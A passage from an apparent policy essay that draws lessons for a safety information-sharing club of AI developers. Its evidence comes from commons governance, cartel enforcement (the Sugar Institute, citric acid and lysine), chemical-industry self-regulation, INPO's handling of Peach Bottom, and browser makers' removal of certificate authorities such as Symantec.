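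Ostrom adds that members of her long-lived groups did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or other ways that could divide them. These groups could ostracise an offender without losing most of what made the group worthwhile. Her cases are good evidence that ordinary people will sometimes carry out a threat to ostracise a neighbour, but they provide very little evidence on whether people would do so to someone like A. In Hirano, the leading families only had to make a donation to the school.

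Villagers also find it much harder to leave. In Valencia the right to water belongs to the land, so a farmer who left the canal would have to stop irrigating his fields. *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems*, from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains that a group can collect a fine without outside help only if the offender would be worse off leaving than paying the fine and continuing to cooperate.

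Membership is worth 2 a month to A. If A's discount factor is 0.95 and it would get nothing outside the club, it would pay a fine of up to 38 to stay in. If it could get findings worth a net 1.5 a month from a private exchange with one of the members, it would pay no more than 9.5. The club can respond by forbidding private exchanges with a firm that leaves, but it must also detect those exchanges.

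Field studies suggest that outside options weaken cooperation. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India in which villages with closer links to towns and markets tended to cooperate less. Other studies they review found that shared management lasts better when people depend heavily on the resource. These findings are correlations too, but they fit the arithmetic. They also suggest that A's commitment could weaken over time without any quarrel, if its own testing teams improved and it needed the club less.

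The remaining principles are easier to adapt. Valencia's water court has met every Thursday for centuries. It hears cases in public, without lawyers, and decides them on the spot. The official from the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. A club could copy the speed and the rule about stepping aside, but it would have to meet in private, since a public hearing could reveal the flaw in dispute. Competition law determines whether competitors may run such a court at all.

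Nesting is less useful to a club of five or six firms, but it could help with smaller developers. Each of the nine Philippine groups manages its own members and money, while their federation looks after the dam. Smaller developers could likewise form their own group and exchange findings with the main club through a shared office. This would give them some protection if the main club broke down, and a large developer would have a little less power over them.

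## How cartels and trade associations punish their members

A club of AI developers has more in common with a cartel, in which competing firms agree to keep prices up, than with villagers who share a canal. The villagers depend on their neighbours, and few of them can leave. A cartel usually consists of a few rivals, each of which would gain by cheating in secret. Because most cartels are illegal, a member can't sue another for breaking the agreement. Prosecutors have left detailed records of how cartel members watched and punished one another.

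Expulsion from a cartel could reward a firm, because the firm could then sell as much as it likes at the high price the remaining members maintain. A safety information club can at least stop sending an expelled firm its findings, so if cartels rarely expel anyone, that is weak evidence about what a club would do. The American sugar refiners are a better guide than most cartels because they also exchanged information and could shut a firm out of the exchange.

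### The Sugar Institute

The Sugar Institute was the trade association of American cane sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled against it. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) reconstructs its workings from trial testimony and the private notes of Louis Place, a vice president at one of the refiners. Fourteen of the country's fifteen refiners joined at the start. They banned secret discounts and standardised their contracts so that a price cut would be hard to hide, and they exchanged figures partly to check on one another. They never fixed prices directly, but within a year the gap between price and cost had doubled as a proportion of the price.

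The institute's rules allowed it to expel a member for any conduct that its board thought harmful. Expulsion required the votes of two thirds of the directors present, and every refiner had a seat on the board. Genesove and Mullin consider the threat unlikely and perhaps not credible, and they describe no expulsion of any refiner. The institute couldn't even require all its members to supply information. One refiner, Arbuckle Brothers, had refused to promise in advance to supply whatever the institute asked for, so the founders agreed that no reporting plan would bind a member that had not approved it.

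The hardest dispute was over sales figures. Members reported their production and deliveries without much trouble, and the staff added up the numbers before passing them on, so no member saw a rival's figures. But American Sugar Refining, the largest member with about a quarter of the market, refused to report its sales. Its president told the other directors in March 1929 that the company's sales were no one else's business. Three more refiners then stopped reporting, including National, the second largest.

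The institute responded by sending the sales totals only to refiners that reported their own sales. This is much like the suspension a safety club might use, and it kept some firms reporting for a time. In February 1930, California and Hawaiian, the third-largest refiner, stopped because five others were not reporting. American, National and Arbuckle said they would never report, and four refiners, including California and Hawaiian, said they would report only if everyone did. The eight that continued had about 28 percent of the market, based on 1927 shares. Two months later only four were left, with 9 percent, and the institute gave up.

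Genesove and Mullin suggest that American may have been large enough to work out market trends from its own sales. If so, it lost little by being cut off, while the others lost the industry's most informative figures. Each departure also made the totals less useful to the remaining firms and more revealing about each of them. The small members of A's club would face much the same problem if they suspended A.

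The same tactic worked with figures on undelivered sugar. The institute wanted customers to take delivery within 30 days, because a refiner could give a favoured buyer a hidden discount by letting that buyer take delivery later. It therefore asked each refiner how much sugar was still undelivered. When some refused to answer, others withheld their own figures or threatened to, and the holdouts gave in. In January 1930 National accused other refiners of misreporting. American and another refiner admitted that they had counted dummy delivery instructions from the grocery chain A&P as real ones. National said it would stop reporting, but agreed a week later to resume if everyone reported honestly.

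The difference was probably that even the largest refiners needed to know about undelivered sugar. A refiner that enforced the deadline while its rivals did not would annoy its customers for nothing. A safety club could look for information that even its largest members need. A large developer with good testing teams may not need other members' jailbreaks, but no amount of testing will reveal an attack under way on a rival's systems. But attack warnings are also the findings that a club would least like to withhold as a punishment.

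The refiners also made concessions to bring in a large firm. California and Hawaiian, the only refiner that had stayed out in 1928, applied to join in September 1929 but insisted on being free to ignore any rule that conflicted with those of another trade association it belonged to. The institute accepted because it expected to enforce its rules more easily with the firm inside.

#### How the refiners dealt with cheating

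Refiners found inventive ways to break the trading rules. One overpaid truckers, who then worked a few hours free for certain customers. The institute hired private investigators to look into brokers and warehouses, and refiners heard about other offences from brokers and customers. They discussed the accusations at their weekly meetings, which prevented some mistakes. At one meeting, an investigator's invoice seemed to show that the refiner Godchaux was selling to a banned broker. Place examined the invoice afterwards and concluded that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping. The institute told the members about the error.

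When the accusation was true, the punishment was usually mild. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of cartel research, reports that outside the South the refiners either ignored violations or matched them. For example, if one firm charged the cheaper barge rate for sugar sent by rail, the others lowered their rail rates to match. They did not start a price war, as the firms in Green and Porter's model would. In the South, where cheating was much more common, California and Hawaiian threatened to ask for the whole code to be suspended in Texas.

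The refiners met every week, so they had plenty of chances to talk one another out of a punishment. Place's notes, which cover about eighteen months, don't show them doing so. This somewhat eases the concern from renegotiation theory that members will agree to drop punishments, but these punishments cost so little that the refiners had little to renegotiate.

Matching would suit a safety club better than expulsion if the members could see what A was holding back. Suppose A shares half its findings, and the small members send A half of theirs in return but still share everything with one another. A then gains 1.5 and loses 0.5, so it is 1 ahead instead of the 2 it would get by sharing in full. Each small member gains 3 from A and 2 from the other two and still loses 2.5, so it is 2.5 ahead, just as it would be if it had kept sending A everything. The only drawback for the small members is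 that punishing A may make it more likely to have an accident that hurts them.

The institute had trouble finding someone to check on members. Godchaux called one of the institute's own investigators inefficient and biased and barred him from its offices. The board then decided to use outside firms, but the accountants it hired to check stored sugar admitted that they had never done that sort of audit. The refiners employed people who knew how to do it, but other members would have doubted their independence. A safety club would face the same choice between expertise and independence, because many of the people best able to judge whether a developer has hidden a finding work for its rivals. A member could also withdraw its permission for an audit, as Godchaux did on the grounds that the institute could not audit another refiner, Colonial, in the same way.

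In 1933 the refiners drafted a replacement code under a new farm law. It would have let the board audit any member and demand reports without asking permission. Offenders could have lost a government licence or had to pay damages. In return, the largest firms would have gained more power over the code, because changing it would have required the consent of refiners with at least two thirds of the market. The refiners had apparently learned that they needed both stronger penalties and the support of their biggest members. The Secretary of Agriculture rejected the draft because it did too little to protect consumers.

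### Making the offender pay the others

Later cartels often found a way to penalise a member without losing it. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how the five largest makers of citric acid, which is used mainly in food and drinks, did this from 1991 to 1995:

1. They gave each firm a share of the market, based on its average sales over the previous three years. The largest, Haarmann and Reimer, got 32 percent, and the smallest got 5 percent.
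2. Every month, each firm reported its sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, one of the five, who passed the figures on to the others by telephone.
3. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports.
4. A firm that had sold more than its share in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from firms that had sold less.

If a firm entitled to sell 20,000 tons sells 22,000, it must buy 2,000 tons from the other members, which gives them back roughly the sales they lost. In November 1991 the cartel penalised its largest member, Haarmann and Reimer, without expelling anyone, by requiring it to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, the second-largest. Haarmann and Reimer seems to have complied.

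With compensation, as with penance, the offender goes on taking part, and the other members would rather collect than forgive. The amount can also be proportionate to the offence, and members don't have to agree on anyone's motives. A citric acid maker had to make the same purchase whether it had cheated or had merely been lucky with its customers. This avoids arguments about guilt that could split a small club.

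Members who report their own figures still have a reason to lie. In the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, a firm that sold more than agreed also had to buy from the others. Ajinomoto, the largest of the five producers, compiled everyone's monthly sales. It hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, nearly 5 percent of its agreed sales for 1992. Another member, Cheil, told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Even so, Harrington and Skrzypacz judge the agreement largely successful.

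In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, a false sales report is easy to notice if all the firms know how much customers bought in total, because the reported sales won't add up. The firms may not know who lied, but they can punish everyone. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that honest reporting is also possible when the total is uncertain, as long as demand doesn't vary too much. A safety club is worse off than either kind of cartel, since nobody knows how many flaws its members found this month, and the number could easily double when one of them releases a new model.

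If a club could measure a shortfall, compensation would work well in the example with A. A's findings are worth 6 a month to each small member, so when A shares only half of them, it saves 0.5 and each small member loses 3. If the club charged A a fee of 1 a month for this and divided it among the other three, each would receive a third of a point. A would still be 1.5 ahead, which is less than it would get by sharing in full but better than leaving. If the club expelled A instead, A would lose the whole 2.5 it still gains from the club, because the exchange isn't worthwhile for the small members without A.

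Safety reports are harder to measure than citric acid sales. One ton of citric acid is much like another, but a club that counted reports would soon receive many trivial ones. If the club based each member's expected contribution on past contributions, as the citric acid makers did with sales, a member could share little in the first few years to keep its target low. A developer that had made its models safer would also have fewer flaws to report, and might be charged for falling short. The club could avoid some of these problems by charging only for things that outsiders can date, such as a late report of an attack that later became public, but this would not cover most withheld findings.

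Cash payments may be simpler than trade in kind. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that produced more than its quota paid 4 dollars for each extra ton into a common fund, and one that produced too little received 2 dollars for each missing ton. Competition authorities might be suspicious of payments between rival AI developers, however good the reason for them.

### What ends a cartel

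Levenstein and Suslow's review suggests that new competitors and disputes over how to divide the gains threaten cartels more than cheating does. In the case studies they examined, which covered 19 industries, new competitors were the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of cartel episodes. Disputes over the gains ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three episodes, or less than a tenth. Some broader surveys attribute around half of all breakdowns to internal conflict, but they count cheating and open disagreement together.

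In a safety club, the equivalent of a bargaining dispute would be an argument about which findings members must share or how much more a large developer should contribute. Such arguments could break up the club even if every member was following the rules. They would probably recur, because a developer's market share and the quality of its models can change a great deal in a year.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) compares 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Antitrust authorities ended nearly 80 percent of them, sometimes after a member had turned the others in. The table shows the share of cartels that used each method and how those cartels fared. Cartels that collapsed "on their own" include those that ended because a member chose to report them.

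| Method | Share of cartels | Risk of collapsing on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed compensation when sales missed the target | About a third | Lower |
| Retaliation actually carried out | 19% | Higher |
| Active help from a trade association | 31% | Lower |
| Exchange of figures to monitor members | 80% | No clear difference |

Cartels that retaliated were often already in trouble, so retaliation may not be what broke them up. Levenstein and Suslow found that members of these cartels tended to disagree about the terms of their agreement, and that punishing one another didn't save the cartel. Compensation could also be partly a sign that a cartel was already healthy, since firms need some trust in one another to agree on it. Their earlier review cites a study in which cartels with self-imposed penalties lasted longer. The two results are compatible if penalties that everyone accepts in advance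 help more than those that members later improvise in anger.

Retaliation sometimes meant a price war, but Mitsubishi, a maker of thermal fax paper, tried cutting off supplies to producers that refused to charge the recommended price. In the cartel for insulated heating pipes, the producer Løgstør rejected terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, and prices in major markets fell by 20 percent. The firms still kept meeting. In that case, the largest member was punishing a smaller one, which is much easier than the reverse. Levenstein and Suslow note in their review that a large firm can be hard to discipline if the rest of the industry is small. They don't count expulsions separately, so their review doesn't show how often cartels removed a member or whether any of those members were large.

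The study's findings on patience are more useful. Cartels were more likely to collapse when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments, but changes in general interest rates made no difference. The second finding fits the earlier arithmetic, in which ordinary interest rates hardly mattered. A developer that expected to run out of money within a year would have little reason to care about its standing in a safety club.

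A member may also stop cooperating as soon as the others lose the power to punish it. The American company Dow and a group of German producers had divided the world market for bromine. When a world war stopped the Germans from exporting, they could no longer retaliate, and Dow began selling in their territories. The players in the laboratory also cut their contributions once nobody could expel them.

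The number of members made no difference to how long cartels lasted. This doesn't necessarily contradict the arithmetic for small clubs, because a member that leaves a cartel becomes a competitor whatever the cartel's size. The sample also includes only cartels that formed and that the authorities caught, so it can't show how many small groups never got started.

### Responsible Care

Legal trade associations, unlike cartels, can publish their rules and expel members openly, but the American chemical industry's main association did not expel members more often than cartels do. In October 1989 the association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care to improve its members' environmental and safety record. The public tended to blame the whole industry for any one company's accident, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in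 Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe how Responsible Care worked in its first decade. The association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, and all of them had to adopt the programme. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress, with no outside check required, and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive.

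The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements. It had only recently begun to contact members that were making slow progress and offer them help, an approach one board member called "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared chemical companies in Responsible Care with those outside it. They needed the comparison because, as Lenox later explained, public pressure and more efficient production were making the whole industry cleaner, so members could have improved without the programme. King and Lenox concluded that the temptation to do too little could outweigh the programme's informal pressure, and that industries will find it hard to regulate themselves without explicit sanctions.

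Membership made it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones, an effect King and Lenox call a smoke screen. A company with a poor record could join, point to its membership after an accident, and change very little. The association's thousands of meetings a year had been good reason to expect a better result. Leading companies could share advice there and find out who was lagging, and a slow company might have been embarrassed in front of its peers.

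Both dangers apply to a safety club. If regulators and customers treat membership as a sign of responsibility, the developers with the most to hide may be the most eager to join. The signed statement of full sharing suggested earlier also looks weaker given that chief executives signed Responsible Care's annual reports. But a club's statement could be more exact, because it is easier to prove that a company hid a particular finding than that it made too little effort to reduce waste.

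An expelled company would also have lost little. Jennifer Nash points out that companies can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. She finds that American associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. An expelled chemical company would still have gained from any improvement in the industry's reputation.

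King and Lenox argue, however, that a company as big as Du Pont gains so much from the industry's good name that it may want to join and improve even if smaller companies free-ride. A dominant AI developer might share some findings for the same reason, without the threat of expulsion.

By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and required members to join a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes need clear and impartial checks on members, often by third parties, and pressure from governments or campaigners. He also cites a federal report crediting his research with Lenox for helping to improve Responsible Care. The industry evidently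 took the criticism seriously, although hiring verifiers does not by itself make members behave better.

Outside checks would probably help a safety club more than they help a chemical programme. Neighbours and regulators can measure some kinds of pollution, but only someone inside a developer can see a jailbreak that it recorded and never reported. An auditor could compare the developer's internal incident log with what it had sent to the club. A large developer might refuse to let the auditor in, or agree and then withdraw permission as Godchaux did. The club would do better to get permission in writing when the developer joins, and to make it hard to revoke.

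## Nuclear operators: pressure on a member that cannot be removed

American nuclear utilities have let one another's engineers inspect their plants since the early 1980s through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit they founded in 1979. Expelling a careless utility would be of little use to the others. The utility could still run its reactor under its licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and INPO's inspectors would no longer be there to notice trouble.

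### Why one utility's accident was everyone's problem

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities created INPO that December. Joseph Rees wrote the history of what followed in *Hostages of Each Other*. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, quotes his finding that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident.

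An accident at one nuclear operator could hurt all the others because they shared a reputation. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Three Mile Island set off a public and regulatory backlash that hurt the whole industry's profits and slowed its growth. Japan went further after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut nearly all its reactors for several years, including many that the tsunami had not touched.

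A shared reputation also gives firms a reason to hide things. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. AI developers that feared a common backlash might likewise warn one another promptly but would rather the public did not find out.

### How INPO applies pressure

*Changing Business as Usual* describes the system as it stood in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites:

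1. A team of about 20 inspects each site every two years. They study its data for two weeks and then spend two weeks there. About a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that one inspection.
2. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.
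4. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website for all its members, without the name of the plant they came from.
5. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), looks at the grades and charges better plants lower premiums.

A safety information club could copy how INPO handles names. Members learn from an incident without being told which plant had it, so reporting is less embarrassing. INPO's staff do know, so they can still press the plant to fix the problem.

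NEIL also makes it hard to leave INPO. A utility that gave up its membership would have to tell NEIL and show how it would get equally good oversight. No utility had left by 2010, but if one had, NEIL's board would probably have discussed cancelling its cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, handle shared risks better than ordinary insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, covered operators' liability to third parties before Three Mile Island.

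INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, or nearly $1 million per reactor. It matched industry salaries to hire inspectors who knew at least as much as the people they inspected.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest known case was Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a long account of the affair. The company passed it to the NRC with a covering letter, Austin (1988), in which it accepted responsibility but maintained that Pate had raised no new substantive issues.

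| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns top executives | |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant its lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Issues a critical report and a fine |
| November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | Chairman privately warns the chief executive |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| August to October 1987 | Warns a committee of the board and returns the grade to 5 | Rejects the company's explanation |
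| January 1988 | Writes to the board | |
| April 1989 | | Allows the plant to restart |

The inspectors who visited in December 1985 listed 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. Only three of the other 44 plants INPO had evaluated over the previous year had received such a low grade. Philadelphia Electric's managers came to the meeting ready to argue and won on four or five points. Pate complained afterwards that the managers were using their knowledge to defend the status quo. The chief executive, Lee Everett, replied that Pate had misread their response and that improvements were under way. But the number of open INPO findings fell only from 26 in 1984 to 25 in 1985 and 23 in 1986.

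The company had also made poor use of other plants' experience. In December 1983 INPO warned its members about a run of mistakes with control rods, which regulate a reactor's power, and followed up with a fuller report. At Peach Bottom, a training coordinator put the report on the operators' required reading list, but an operations engineer took it off. The plant had its own control rod error in March 1986, though INPO's investigator doubted that training was a major cause. A safety club could have the same problem with a member that receives every warning but acts on few of them.

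The regulator had little more success. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for errors that it thought showed complacency among the operators. The NRC's senior staff official wrote to Everett, and in November the NRC's chairman met him privately.

Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to management and, when nothing improved, told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the shutdown a week later.

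Philadelphia Electric removed the plant manager, shift supervisors and many operators, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have lost a job. At Everett's request, INPO set up a panel of experts, mostly from other utilities, to advise on the recovery. The panel twice told the company's executives that they were failing to accept their own responsibility.

The executives also withheld information. The company had interviewed staff about the sleeping, but in early December it refused to let INPO read the interviews. Pate called the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. After a long argument, the company let one INPO manager read the material at its offices. He found about seven inches of paper and no written analysis. Witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company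 had told INPO about some of this in May, but the interviews suggested the problems were more serious and widespread.

Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the company's top management for it. He wanted new people from outside and consequences for the executives responsible. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. John Austin, the company's president, resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), an advocacy group. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, citing Rees, credits INPO with removing both the chief executive and the chief operating officer. It also says that INPO leaked damaging information to the NRC, but Pate had asked the company to send this letter there openly.

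The NRC later fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in its history (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

### Peer pressure or the power behind it

INPO's persuasion didn't work until the regulator acted. For 27 months INPO warned the company's top executives in meetings, letters and extra inspections, yet the operators' conduct was still bad enough for the NRC to close the plant. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the shutdown to INPO's concerns, but the NRC's documents point to the reports of sleeping operators. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that investigators had validated information about the operators before the NRC issued the order. INPO doesn't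 seem to have known about the sleeping. Pate's chronology first mentions it in the entry for the shutdown, less than five months after INPO had raised the plant's grade.

There is still a good case that peer pressure changed the company's management. The NRC's order closed the plant but left the top executives in place, and for months they went on blaming the operators. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements probably wouldn't last. He was asking for more than he expected the regulator to require. Austin resigned 23 days after Pate wrote to the board.

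The letter may instead have worked because the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant. Pate had made similar criticisms in January 1986, when the plant was open, and the executives had kept their jobs. By January 1988 the reactors had been idle for more than nine months. At a public meeting, the NRC's commissioners had already refused to accept that the trouble lay mainly at the plant and not at headquarters.

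The second reading fits Peach Bottom better, although neither body seems to have been enough alone. The NRC's small fine and private warnings had achieved no more than INPO's warnings. The company changed only after a penalty it could not ignore, and INPO then directed the pressure at the people in charge.

The role of the insurer, NEIL, is harder to judge, because neither Pate nor the Deepwater Horizon commission describes anything it did about the plant's problems. In 1984 Philadelphia Electric had told INPO to send NEIL its evaluation reports, as its insurance required, so NEIL could have known about the problems well before the shutdown.

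Peach Bottom may have made persuasion more effective afterwards, because executives elsewhere had seen how much INPO's criticism could hurt them. No site received a 5 between the late 1980s and 2010. Over roughly the same period, emergency shutdowns became much rarer and the industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. However, INPO assigned the grades itself, and the NRC also regulated all these plants. There were also no non-members to compare them with, whereas Responsible Care had such a group. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an argument by Gunningham and Rees that the industry keeps policing itself partly because it fears tighter regulation.

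#### Telling more people instead of cutting the member off

INPO used graduated sanctions at Peach Bottom, but it did not take away any of the plant's benefits and kept inspecting and advising the plant throughout. It reported the problem first to the plant's managers and top executives, then to a committee of the board, and finally to the whole board, the co-owners, the insurer and the regulator. Each step made the problem more embarrassing or expensive for the executives.

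This would suit a club that would lose too much by expelling A, the large developer in the earlier example, because a letter to A's directors would do the small members almost no harm. A would also keep receiving warnings, so the letter would not make an accident more likely. A might retaliate by sharing less. That was a smaller danger for INPO, because its inspectors could see much of what they needed directly and other utilities didn't depend on findings from Philadelphia Electric. So Peach Bottom is good evidence about pressing a member whose accidents would hurt everyone, but weaker evidence about pressing one whose information everyone needs.

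The method also needs a board that will listen. Philadelphia Electric's directors formed a special committee and visited Pate in Atlanta. The directors of an AI company might be less independent of its founder.

### INPO now, and as a model for AI

INPO still inspects plants and gives their operators report cards, and NEIL still uses its inspections in setting premiums. According to the commission's chapter, the Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too gently and has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

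Several nuclear startups are avoiding requests to join INPO, according to Futurism, which cites reporting by E&E News. The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, may be weaker too. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects to 2025 executive orders that gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rulemaking and demanded faster licensing. If INPO's influence depends on the NRC as much as Peach Bottom suggests, these changes could make careless operators harder to discipline.

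Many writers on AI see the nuclear industry as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on domestic safety regulation are generally optimistic about borrowing from it. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that the largest AI firms, like nuclear operators, are hostages of one another, and that nuclear self-regulation is a blueprint for them. He points out that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. The utilities that founded INPO had much less of this problem because most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a careless utility could ruin the others' reputation but would not take their customers.

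*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges critics who say that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, involve central control, physical limits and distinct disasters. It replies that its comparison is with civilian power. This only partly answers the critics, because a power plant is also a physical object at a fixed site, where inspectors can watch people work.

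The Deepwater Horizon commission worried about similar differences when it considered a body like INPO for oil companies. Nuclear plants use a few well-known designs, while offshore drilling keeps changing, and the head of the offshore regulator warned that inspections might expose companies' proprietary technology. AI developers have even more reason to worry, because an engineer from a rival who spent two weeks reading incident logs could learn a great deal about an unreleased model. A safety club would probably have to use permanent staff or outside auditors, and match what developers pay.

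AI developers also lack a regulator with the NRC's role. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the voluntary accord developers signed at the White House needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the Frontier Model Forum as the beginnings of an INPO, but says the Forum has a very long way to go. The paper proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that could also police them.

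It doubts that developers would set up such an insurer without being made to, and the nuclear industry's history supports this. A 1975 law had already made all American operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, though they would pay only after it happened. They did not create INPO or NEIL until after Three Mile Island.

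## Expulsions from internet security programmes

Browser makers can remove a careless firm and leave it with little business, which the nuclear industry could not do. They have done this several times to certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities. The largest was Symantec, which Google decided to stop trusting in 2017. Two years earlier, Symantec had accounted for more than 30 percent of valid certificates.

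When someone opens a bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document issued by a certificate authority. Before issuing it, the authority is supposed to confirm that the applicant controls the site's address. An authority can generally issue a certificate for any site, so a careless authority endangers even the sites that buy their certificates elsewhere.

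Each browser maker decides which certificate authorities to trust. If Chrome stops trusting an authority, visitors to its customers' sites see a full-page warning, and the customers soon need another supplier. *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) lets Google, at its sole discretion, remove an authority that breaks the rules or limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts. The authorities have no vote on these penalties, although they write most of the rules with browser makers in the CA/Browser Forum. Nobody, including Google, can grant exceptions to those rules.

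### Authorities must report themselves

An authority that breaks any rule, even one of its own, has to say so in public. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2026), which come from a database that several browser makers share, give it 72 hours to disclose the problem and 14 days to publish a full report. The report must explain the cause, why nobody noticed earlier and what the authority will change. Anyone may ask questions, and the authority has a week to reply. If publication would help attackers, the authority can report confidentially and publish once the danger has passed. For serious vulnerabilities, Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* also requires notice within 24 hours. (Mozilla makes the Firefox browser.)

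Many of the reports concern minor failures. In *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026), Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, admitted that it had missed a 15 June deadline to add a required statement to a policy document. It had known about the deadline.

Reporting late is itself an offence. In 2026 the authority ANF AC wrongly decided that it didn't have to report three audit findings. After a comment from Google's Chrome team, it had to file a fourth report about the delay. That report is labelled a disclosure failure on Bugzilla, the public site where authorities file their reports.

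Browser makers try not to punish authorities for reporting often. Under the CCADB guidelines, the number of reports matters less than their quality. Google's *CABF F2F 62 Chrome Browser Update* (2024) told authorities that incident reports should be "boring", meaning routine. It said Google weighs whether the authority understands the cause, has a convincing plan and kept its earlier promises, as well as how serious the danger was. A safety information club could judge its members similarly. A developer that reported ten flaws and explained them well would then be in better standing than one that reported two and was vague about both.

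Outsiders can often catch a certificate authority that stays silent about a problem, because certificates are public and authorities now record them in logs that anyone can search. A safety information club would lack this advantage because unreported jailbreaks are not public.

### How Google removed Symantec

Symantec sold certificates under several brands, including GeoTrust and Thawte. Between 2009 and 2015 its staff issued many test certificates for web addresses that the company didn't own, including some of Google's. Symantec fired three employees and had to update its "final" report more than once as the problem turned out to be larger than it had reported. Google (2015) asked for assurances, including that Symantec's audit logs were safe from tampering, and warned that it might take further action. It also made Symantec log all new certificates from June 2016.

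In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla mailing list drew attention to more faulty certificates. Most of the problems were at CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that could issue certificates in Symantec's name. Google wrote that the number had grown from 127 to at least 30,000 as it asked more questions, but the two figures measure different things. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* counts 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert. The 30,000 is roughly the number of certificates from all four partners, and Symantec could no longer be sure that anyone had checked them properly.

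Symantec had relied on audits to supervise its partners. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another partner, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor, and a later audit found poorly trained people issuing certificates on an insecure network. Symantec made Certsuperior fix the problems but did not check the certificates it had already issued. A safety club that hired auditors to read members' incident logs could miss problems in the same way if it let each member choose the auditor or decide which logs to show.

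Concealment counted heavily against Symantec. It had discovered earlier that three partners had issued Extended Validation certificates, the highest grade, without the required audits, but it had not told Mozilla. Google complained that Symantec took more than a month to make a full disclosure in 2017 and often supplied important facts only when asked.

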